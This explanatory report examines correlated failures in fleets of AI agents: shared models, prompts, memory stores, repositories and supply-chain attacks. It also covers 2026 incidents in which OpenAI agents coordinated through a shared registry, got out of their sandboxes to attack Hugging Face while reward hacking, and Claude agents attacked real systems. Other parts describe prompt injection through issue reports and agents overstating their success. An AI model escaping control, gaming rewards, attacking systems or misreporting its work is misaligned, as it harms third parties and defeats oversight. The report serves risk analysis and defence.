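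Goel and colleagues built a measure that covers right and wrong answers together. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the similarity of two models is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would give the same answer about 81% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, κ is about 0.5. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

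Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers. They also had nine models grade other models' answers. Every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it, after controlling for those models' actual accuracy. This bias is a concern for operators who use one agent to check another.

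Some of this similarity may come from the questions rather than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) re-examined leaderboard data and allowed for some questions being harder than others. The estimated correlations then shrank considerably, and some turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, and doubted that difficulty explained why similarity grew among better models. The two results are compatible, since difficulty could account for much of the overall correlation without explaining that growth.

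When two agents fail together, an operator deciding what to stop needs to know why. If they failed because their shared model has a weakness that other models lack, moving the work to another model should help. If they failed because the task is hard for every model, switching models won't help, and the operator should withdraw the task instead.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this directly for 67 models from 21 suppliers, using MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model answered, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed rate rests on few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

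Chen's automatic grader may also have rejected some correct answers. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on these questions, although DeepSeek had reported 97.3% on MATH-500 for its R1 model in January 2025, and an earlier version of the grader had lowered one model's score by 26 percentage points. If the grader rejects the right answer to a question, all 67 models fail that question together. Wrong answer keys have the same effect. They may explain some of the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), particularly the one on which all 37 gave the same answer.

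Chen also found that, of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, none was answered wrongly by all 52 models tested. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for free answers, every model got the same ten wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually pick the right answer by luck. Agents seldom choose from a short list, so multiple-choice exams probably understate how often they would all fail. However, other AI models marked the free answers, and these can share mistakes too.

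None of these experiments counted failures among deployed agents, and the evidence there is still as limited as the International AI Safety Report 2026 found it to be. The studies give good reason to reject the assumption that agents fail independently, but they don't provide a value of β that an operator could use for agents that send payments or edit code.

### Mixing models from different makers

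Operators are usually advised to use models from more than one maker, and doing so makes errors less alike. In the experiment with numerical estimates, the correlation between single answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from two different ones. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three models of similar quality. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average.

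The gain from voting depends on the models being of similar quality. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of unequal quality, the group's vote was on average less accurate than its best member, by ten percentage points on the harder questions. Two weaker models can outvote a better one. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

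*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested a vote among three agents, each running on a different model, on the task of reporting chemicals' hazard codes. In the harder part of the test, one agent failed 30 of 70 runs and another failed 7 of 69, while the third, running on GPT-5-mini, never failed. The vote also did well, but the sample was too small to show whether it was better or worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

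Models from different makers still learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from each other's outputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is a little unfair, because the human range comes from other research, and any sensible forecaster will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Even so, asking all three models added little to asking one. In the study of numerical estimates, averaging 15 models left their shared bias almost unchanged, whereas independent biases would have shrunk nearly fourfold.

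These results mostly concern voting, where several models do the same task. An operator can also divide the work, so that half the agents run on one maker's model and half on another's. This limits how many agents one bad update can affect, but it doesn't correct wrong answers.

If each model supplier has a 2% chance of releasing a harmful update in any month, independently of other suppliers, a fleet of 40 agents that relies on one supplier will have all 40 affected in 2% of months. If the fleet is split evenly between two suppliers, at least half the agents are affected in about 4% of months, but all 40 are affected in only 0.04%. The average number of affected agents is 0.8 a month either way. Splitting the fleet replaces rare, large incidents with smaller ones that happen about twice as often, and half the agents can usually keep working during an incident. That may well be a good tradeoff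 for a hospital or a bank.

Using a second model also costs money. The operator has to test both models whenever the prompts or tools change, and a prompt that works well with one may need rewriting for the other. If the second model is clearly worse, half the work will suffer every day to guard against a failure that may never happen. Choosing a second model that fails on different tasks takes testing too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to predict joint failures from differences in how models generate text, which might make that choice cheaper.

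Makers of different AI models may also rely on the same cloud or network companies. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Cloudflare traced it to a configuration file that had grown too large. In September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at the same time. The timing alone does not establish a common cause, because people who leave one failed service can overload the next, and separate faults sometimes coincide. Only a diagnosis from one of the companies or their suppliers, like Cloudflare's in 2025, can show whether the outages shared a cause.

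An outage can be serious even though it stops agents instead of making them misbehave, because it can also stop the agents that monitor the fleet and any that the operator needs for repairs. A backup model helps only if the operator can still reach it during the outage, so it needs separate hosting as well as a separate maker.

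## Faults carried by shared prompts, memory and repositories

A fault in shared context can affect agents that use models from several makers at once, because the harness puts the system prompt, stored notes and retrieved documents into the input of whichever model it calls. Changing models does not help if the new model reads the same faulty text. The operator can often correct such a fault without waiting for a supplier, and may have a record of when it arrived. But agents can write to much of the text they read, which they can't do to a model's weights, so the fault can multiply and can come back after the operator has restarted every agent.

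### System prompts and templates

Most harnesses send the system prompt to the model with every request. An edit to a shared prompt reaches each agent as soon as its harness loads the new text. Restarting the agents does not remove a fault that is still in the prompt, so the operator has to correct the text and make sure every agent loads the correction. A harness that loads the prompt only at the start of a session may keep using the old text for hours. Templates can take longer to correct, because agents that customers built from a template may hold their own copies of its text.

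Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had three such faults in 2025. It replies separately to each person who mentions it on the social network X, but every reply comes from the same model under the same prompt, so Grok is much like a fleet of identical agents. In February an employee added an instruction to the prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that X users spotted the line because xAI let people read the prompt, and that the company removed it at once.

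At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes such replies to a question about a baseball player and another about a picture of a dog. When users objected, Grok apologised and then immediately returned to the subject. Corrections made in conversation could not last because the prompt was still part of the input for the next reply.

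xAI restored the previous prompt and began to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers keep and share code. Whoever made the change had got round the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, so xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The change may also have affected replies on other subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts could explain both failures. xAI had not confirmed a link, and the published wording of that instruction came from Grok, which could have made it up. Still, a check limited to replies about South Africa would have missed the second failure.

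The July failure began with a software update rather than an edit to the prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before Grok's reply bot, and the update added discarded instructions to the bot's input. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem the next morning but did not switch the bot off until shortly after 3 p.m. By then the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

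To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. The company blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people, another asked it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and a third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging. Under these instructions, Grok echoed earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones. None of the lines mentions race or religion, and a reviewer who read them in advance might well have approved them.

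xAI stopped only the bot on X. KEYT, a local news site, reported that people could still talk to Grok in a private tab, and the company said that the fault had not affected any other service that used a Grok model. If that is right, the weights alone were not to blame. The model may still have contributed, because xAI's tests showed only that the lines mattered to Grok, and another company's model might have read them and stayed polite. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt, and he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model. The cause could well have been the combination of model and prompt, as with an ambiguous line that only one model misreads.

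Outsiders would have found the July fault hard to date. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's system prompt the day before. The new text told Grok to assume the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Anyone looking for a recent change would have found this one first and might have stopped there. The lines that xAI blamed came from code elsewhere, so a history of the prompt file would not have shown them. The Decoder had pointed out another gap in the spring, when Grok's answers about Musk and Trump changed even though xAI said the prompt had not. To date a fault of this kind, an operator needs to keep the whole text that each model received, along with the model's version.

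After deleting the instructions, xAI also had to take down posts that Grok had written under them, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported. A few days later, users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the viral joke about MechaHitler. xAI said in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025) that it had adjusted the prompts again. Willison thought the most relevant published change was a new line telling Grok not to rely on beliefs it had stated in the past. By then the company had replaced both the instructions and the model, but the old output was still on the web, which xAI had no way to clean.

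### Memory and retrieval stores

Agents also have memories that their operators can clean. Some agents load a file of notes at the start of each task. Others use a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches for task-relevant passages to add to the model's input. These agents receive a bad entry only when their task resembles the entry's subject, so ten agents may share a store for a month before a second agent receives the entry that misled the first.

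A flaw can enter shared memory through an agent's mistake or through an outsider's email that an agent summarises, and a saved fact can go out of date. Restarting an agent clears its working context but not the memory, which is meant to survive restarts. Removing the flaw means either correcting the entry and everything agents have since derived from it, or restoring the whole memory to an earlier date and losing the good entries added after that.

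In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, repeated corrections did little to change the agents' belief in a contact list that didn't exist. Reid and colleagues report that one agent, Claude Opus, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, and that the search took more than eight hours of each agent's time before a human ended it. They think the false belief persisted partly because the agents' persistent memory and stored files anchored them to it. How common this is remains unclear. They note that existing tests measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer from other agents, but not how firmly they hold on to it afterwards. They recommend labelling each shared file with its author and the evidence behind it, which would have shown that Claude Sonnet had created an empty file rather than found a real list.

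Shared memory can also pass on information that is true but confidential. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private details in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions in their prompts. Cleaning the memory prevents further leaks from it but can't undo earlier ones.

The best recent figures on how bad records affect agents come from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026). The study used 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps, such as email and payments, with up to six versions of each task and 3,678 versions in all. Every version of a task had the same instruction and correct result. One version was clean, others each contained a single problem, and the last contained all the problems that suited the task.

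Three of the four problems were pieces of text. One was a request from somebody other than the user to change what the user wanted, for instance an email giving the agent a different password from the one the user had chosen. Another was an instruction in a record to do something unrelated to the task. The third prompted the agent to make changes in an app that the task did not involve. The fourth problem was technical, an error returned by an attempt to save something that left it unclear whether the change had gone through. Ordinary code checked the final state of the apps, so the results did not depend on an AI judge.

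| | Clean version | Version with all the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate of 16 models | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| Pass rate of Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| Runs in which the agent overstated its success | 27.4% | 61.4% |

The request from somebody other than the user did the most damage. On its own, it made the models fail an average of 42.2% of the tasks they had passed in the clean version, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 73.3%. All 16 models did worse when the problems were present, so an operator could not have avoided the damage by choosing another of them. The strongest models lost the most percentage points, though they also started with higher scores.

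Retrying did not help much either. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the clean tasks on a single attempt. When the problems were present, it passed only 44%, even when Lia and Roy Dipta counted the best of four attempts. Of the 13 models that made four attempts, 12 showed the same pattern. If an operator restarts an agent without cleaning its records, the agent is in much the same position as a model on its second attempt.

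These are not rates for a working fleet. Each agent worked alone in its own copy of the apps, so the experiment doesn't measure how agents contaminate each other's memory. Lia and Roy Dipta also made sure the agents would find the bad text, usually by adding a sentence to the task telling them to read the user's messages. In a real memory store, many agents would never retrieve the bad entry. A drop in every model's average score also does not establish that the models failed on the same tasks, which an operator would need to know to estimate joint failures.

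### Repositories

Coding agents usually read a repository's instruction files when a session begins and its source code as the task requires. The programs that run these agents also read settings files. They may act on these settings as soon as someone opens the repository, before the model produces any output, so even a careful model can't protect against a bad settings file.

Anyone who can commit to a repository, including an agent, can introduce a flaw. Restarting the agent does not remove the flaw, because the agent reads the same files again. Reverting the commit removes it from one branch, but other branches and local copies keep it until someone updates them. However, repositories have the best records of any shared context, since version control stores the date, author and exact text of every change. An operator can find out within minutes when a bad line was added, although the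 date alone does not show who read it.

One commit in June 2026 affected users of tools from several companies. An attacker used a contributor's account to add five settings files to durabletask, a Microsoft project on GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity as saying that the files ran malicious code when a developer opened the repository in any of four tools. Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* lists the targets as Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and the editor Visual Studio Code. Because the files targeted both Claude Code and Gemini CLI, switching from Claude to Gemini would not have protected a developer.

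GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. OpenSourceMalware thinks an automatic rule may have triggered the shutdown, but says this is unconfirmed. *GitHub nukes 70 Microsoft repos, breaks pipelines, suspected worm infections* reports that the shutdown broke builds for people whose software depended on those repositories. StepSecurity's analysis traced the attack to a single commit in a single repository. Some of the other 72 may have been clean, but GitHub could hardly have checked them all in under two minutes.

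The contributor's account had already been involved in a malicious release of the durabletask package in May. The attacker could evidently still use the account after that release was removed. Backslash Security, which sells security software, advises organisations to check editor and agent settings on every branch, as well as installed packages.

### Packages, extensions and tool servers

A package or extension reaches an agent when someone installs or updates it, and many programs do this automatically. The installed copy stays on the machine even after restarts. Withdrawing a bad version from the registry, the public catalogue from which people install packages, protects only those who have not installed it yet. Everyone else has to update, remove anything the package left behind and replace any passwords it may have copied.

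The makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, published an unusually full account of such a case. In December 2025 they set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that a report with hidden instructions could therefore make the agent carry out an attacker's instructions. The agent had no access to the credentials the company used to publish its software, but it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the process that did. An attacker could use the cache to get from the agent to that process.

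Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. The company did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. Staff checked the result on a management page, which showed no active tokens.

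At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an outsider used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Eight hours later the company had published a clean version and revoked the token. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. Its title slightly overstates the finding, since one machine can download a package more than once.

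Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that posed no security risk. The blog post treats the installation as more serious, noting that thousands of people had an agent with full access to their systems installed without their consent. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately. An operator who checked only that every copy of Cline was up to date would have left an agent it didn't know about running on some of its machines.

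The company then had to work out what else the attacker might have changed. Users were exposed for eight hours, but the credentials had been at risk since the sorting agent started work on 21 December. The company therefore checked every release from then until 17 February, across four distribution channels, against its records of authorised changes. For npm, it also compared the packages with the source code file by file. It found no other unauthorised release. Cline's extensions for code editors came through other channels, whose credentials had been replaced correctly or never exposed, so people who used only those extensions did not need to take any action.

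In July 2025, someone slipped a destructive instruction into version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. The extension had more than 964,000 installations across all versions, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). The release did no known damage. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running. AWS still withdrew the version and told customers to stop using every installed copy, including modified copies made by others. An operator who counted only failures would have had no reason to act, even though every copy of the release contained the same bad code.

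The malicious Nx packages of August 2025 did run. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, and people download it 4.6 million times a week. The malicious versions used AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon to look for data worth stealing (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). They also published stolen login tokens on GitHub. In a second wave, an attacker used such tokens to make private repositories public, which uninstalling Nx would not have prevented. The security company Wiz counted more than 190 affected users and organisations and over 3,000 repositories (cited in The Hacker News, 2025). Wiz could not tell whether the same attacker was behind both waves, since anyone could have picked up the published tokens.

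For this reason, the security company Socket advised developers to replace all their passwords and keys after attackers compromised 42 packages from the TanStack project in May 2026, as heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports. Cline now also publishes a signed record linking each release to a version of its source code. That would expose a release like the one in February, which came from outside the company's normal process, but it would not help if the source code itself were bad. Backslash Security notes that the attackers behind the June 2026 campaign had earlier published malicious packages with valid records.

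Tool servers are harder to keep at a fixed version than packages, because the operator may not have a copy. When the owner of a remote server changes what a tool does, or the description that agents read before using it, every connected agent can get the change the next time it connects, so a restart may introduce a fault. The operator can disconnect the server, but can return to the old version only if the owner has kept it available. Servers and registries can also carry text between agents that can write to them, so they may connect agents that the operator believed were separate.

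### From common cause to cascade

Suppose 20 agents read the same store of notes, and one note wrongly states that customers inactive for 90 days have agreed to have their records deleted. The failure is common-mode at first, but it becomes a cascade once an agent saves a summary that repeats the claim and other agents act on that summary.

The claim can spread to new notes quickly. If 20 agents each finish one task an hour, and 2% of tasks lead to a new note that repeats the claim, the chance that at least one copy exists is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, after an hour and 87% after five hours (100 tasks). Deleting the original note within the first hour will therefore probably remove the whole fault, but after five hours it probably won't.

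Copies can also produce further copies. Let m be the average number of new copies each note leads to before someone corrects or deletes it. If m is less than 1 and the copies spread independently, the expected total, including the original, is 1/(1 − m). That comes to two notes if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is greater than 1, the number can keep growing until people intervene or the agents run out of relevant tasks. The operator can lower m by letting fewer agents write to the store, or by having agents check important claims against an outside source, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The models matter less, since a mixture of them did not stop the false belief from spreading in the AI Village.

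Restarting agents before the store is fully clean can undo the repair. Suppose the operator deletes the original note and restarts all 20 agents, but two copies remain. The agents begin with clean working contexts, look up the rule on inactive customers, find a copy and start deleting records again. If the operator cleans the store first but one agent is still running with the claim in its working context, that agent may write it back later. The safer order is to stop every agent that can write to the store, or at least block its writes, then clean the store, and only then restart the agents with fresh contexts.

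Finding every copy is the difficult part, because agents rarely repeat a claim word for word when they summarise it, and a search for the original sentence will miss the paraphrases. An operator who has a backup and knows the date of the first bad note can avoid the search by restoring the store to an earlier date, but the fleet then loses everything useful it has saved since. If the claim has spread to a second store or a repository, the operator has to restore that as well.

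## The 2026 laboratory incidents and what was stopped after each

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a shared store of software packages as a message board in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of AI agents acting together in an unauthorised attack. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems. Both companies halted tests and training, and OpenAI also shut down a family of models. They used different criteria to decide what to stop, and some criteria fitted the cause better than others.

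### From message board to attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Every agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But all the agents could install packages from one internal company registry, and many used the same credential to do so.

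According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file its task required and left a note in the registry asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the registry in this way, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.

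By 4 July the agents were so active that the registry crashed, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the registry offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a rebuilt copy without the old messages. When it resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the leaders handling incidents were still unaware of the message board and its significance. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several such missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

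Within a day of the restart, the isolation had failed again. The agents had a new message board and access to the internet, where they found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used the tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain administrator access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The main independent evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

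The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, do most of the analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The details of METR's account are therefore less certain than the overall counts.

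Published dates for the attack vary, mostly because they refer to different events. METR gives both 7 and 8 July as the start of the test runs. Its earliest transcripts begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, which fits OpenAI's date for resuming the tests. Agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July. They set up one message board that afternoon and another, which became the main one, at about 23:00. Dubach reports on a personal website that the first action Hugging Face could recover was on 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

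The attack itself lasted from 11 to 13 July, but some accounts start earlier because they include the preparations. METR's report gives its investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. The difference hardly affects the findings because nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

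Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI linked the break-in to one of its models only on 20 July, after a separate alert about its own systems, and disclosed the link the next day.

### What the agents had in common

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% figure alone doesn't show that agents running on the research model were more likely to join the attack, because a model that runs 95% of all agents would also run about 95% of the attackers if agents on every model were equally likely to join.

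A fairer comparison counts only the agents that reached the board. METR's search for these found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model, about 62% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are rough estimates, and the agents on the two models may not have been active at the same times. The estimates suggest that agents on the research model were more likely to join, but agents on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined, so the fault was not unique to one set of weights.

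The two models may have learned similar habits in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by tampering with systems outside their task. Both became more common during training that contributed to the research model. That model had also trained while the first message board existed, which OpenAI thinks probably made the idea of a board more obvious to it later. Replacing the registry erased the messages, but the model kept what it had learned from using them.

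Anthropic tested a similar explanation by deliberately training one of its own models on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training, and neither did several public models. This is good evidence that rewards for cheating can cause such behaviour, although another language model simulated all the systems under attack, and OpenAI's training was different.

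Agents were also more likely to discuss tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym had 198 of these among its 898 tasks, and METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's authors that 30 to 40% are impossible to solve as intended. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this difference may be because agents worked longer on hard tasks and so had more chances to find the board.

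Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers. They could have passed by submitting these codes, but they had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that a grader would inspect their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. This shared mistake helped to send hundreds of agents after the same target. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 gave access to the scoring system, or information about it, as a reason, though an AI tool did the classification and METR did not check it closely.

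The registry allowed the agents to act on this belief together. When one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The attack therefore spread as a cascade among agents that had come to the board for common reasons. Without a shared registry, the agents might still have cheated separately, but METR doubts that they could have achieved as much, because some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the rest.

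All the agents ran without the usual safeguards so that OpenAI could measure the models' full abilities. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the system prompt and harness from its commercial products, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that the model and its surroundings together caused the fault.

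### The agents that stayed out

About 500 agents used the message board but did not join the attack, although they had the same registry and kind of task as those that did, and most had the same model. Timing probably explains most of these cases, so they are weak evidence against a shared cause. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them joined, so at most 53 stayed out. Most of the other 450 or so agents that did not join had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it had faded.

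A few agents held back. In its written reasoning, one described another agent's uploads as malicious and concluded that it should avoid them. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Such restraint was very rare, and a model whose outputs vary by chance would be expected to refuse occasionally.

The many thousands of agents that never used the board are harder to interpret. Some had tasks they could solve honestly. Others may have had too little time to find the board, or may have run on models less likely to look for it. Their good behaviour would count in a model's favour only if they had faced the same conditions as the agents that misbehaved. If an operator cleared them on their record alone, then gave them unsolvable tasks and several days to work, they could easily set up another message board.

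### What OpenAI stopped

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack in time to stop it. But at about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know which. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. The fall does not show that stopping the coordinators was enough, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for.

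OpenAI's deliberate stops came in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or cut off | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The registry and the agents' credentials | Shared component |
| 19–20 July | All ExploitGym tests | Task |
| 20 July | Outbound network access for agents in the research environment | Environment |
| 23–29 July | All work on the research model's family | Model |
| 25 July | Training and use of the research model and models derived from it | Model and its descendants |
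| August | Some reinforcement learning, and Astra and cyber work below a new security standard | Capability |
| September | Work involving tools for the most capable models | Capability and permissions |

The first stop was too narrow because OpenAI treated the July crash mainly as a security flaw in the registry. It repaired the flaw and restarted the same kind of test with the same model. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems.

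One group of agents active that day ran on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. These agents regained administrator access to the registry with keys and code that earlier agents had left there. If OpenAI had stopped only the research model after the Hugging Face attack, this second model could still have continued what the first had started. Stopping the tests and closing the registry applied to both models, whichever was more at fault.

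Stopping the research model's family took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all such work by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, still in light use. It locked the weights away and said that any model would return only for specific kinds of work and under new restrictions. According to Axios, OpenAI's first public account called the research model a pre-release model. The technical report instead describes it as a prototype that the company never meant to release, so stopping it interrupted some research but did not affect a product.

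The technical report does not list a similar stop for GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's investigators were still using that model in August. OpenAI's test with commercial safeguards somewhat supports treating the public version differently. The agents in the attack used the same model as the public version, but with a different prompt, harness and filters.

In August the criterion for stopping work changed from what a model had done to what it might be able to do. OpenAI required its strictest security for all cyber-related work and for all work on Astra, because that model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Much of this work remained paused until the company could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The shutdown was precautionary for Astra, since Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's statement that the model had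 no part in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary. Training rewards were a likely cause of the July attack, so pausing training made more sense than it would have after a leaked password, for example. The pause would not have changed the behavior of models that had already finished training.

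On 20 September, a single agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which it defined broadly. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so the September failure may not have been the only reason for it. OpenAI reportedly resumed the work on 1 October.

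This pause took tool access away from a whole class of models, which could still produce text but couldn't open a network connection. The scope was very wide for one agent's failure, though easier to defend because OpenAI had twice underestimated a local problem that summer. The manual stop was faster than in July but still slow by the company's own standard. Under its August plan, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI was also developing tools to halt tests by type of agent, task or workload, so that responders would not have to find runs one by one.

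### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six took place in environments provided by Irregular, a contractor that helps AI companies test their models' hacking skills.

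The agents had to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

| Model | How it reached a real system | What it did when the system appeared to be real |
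|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Its fictional target had the same name as a real website | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | It could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

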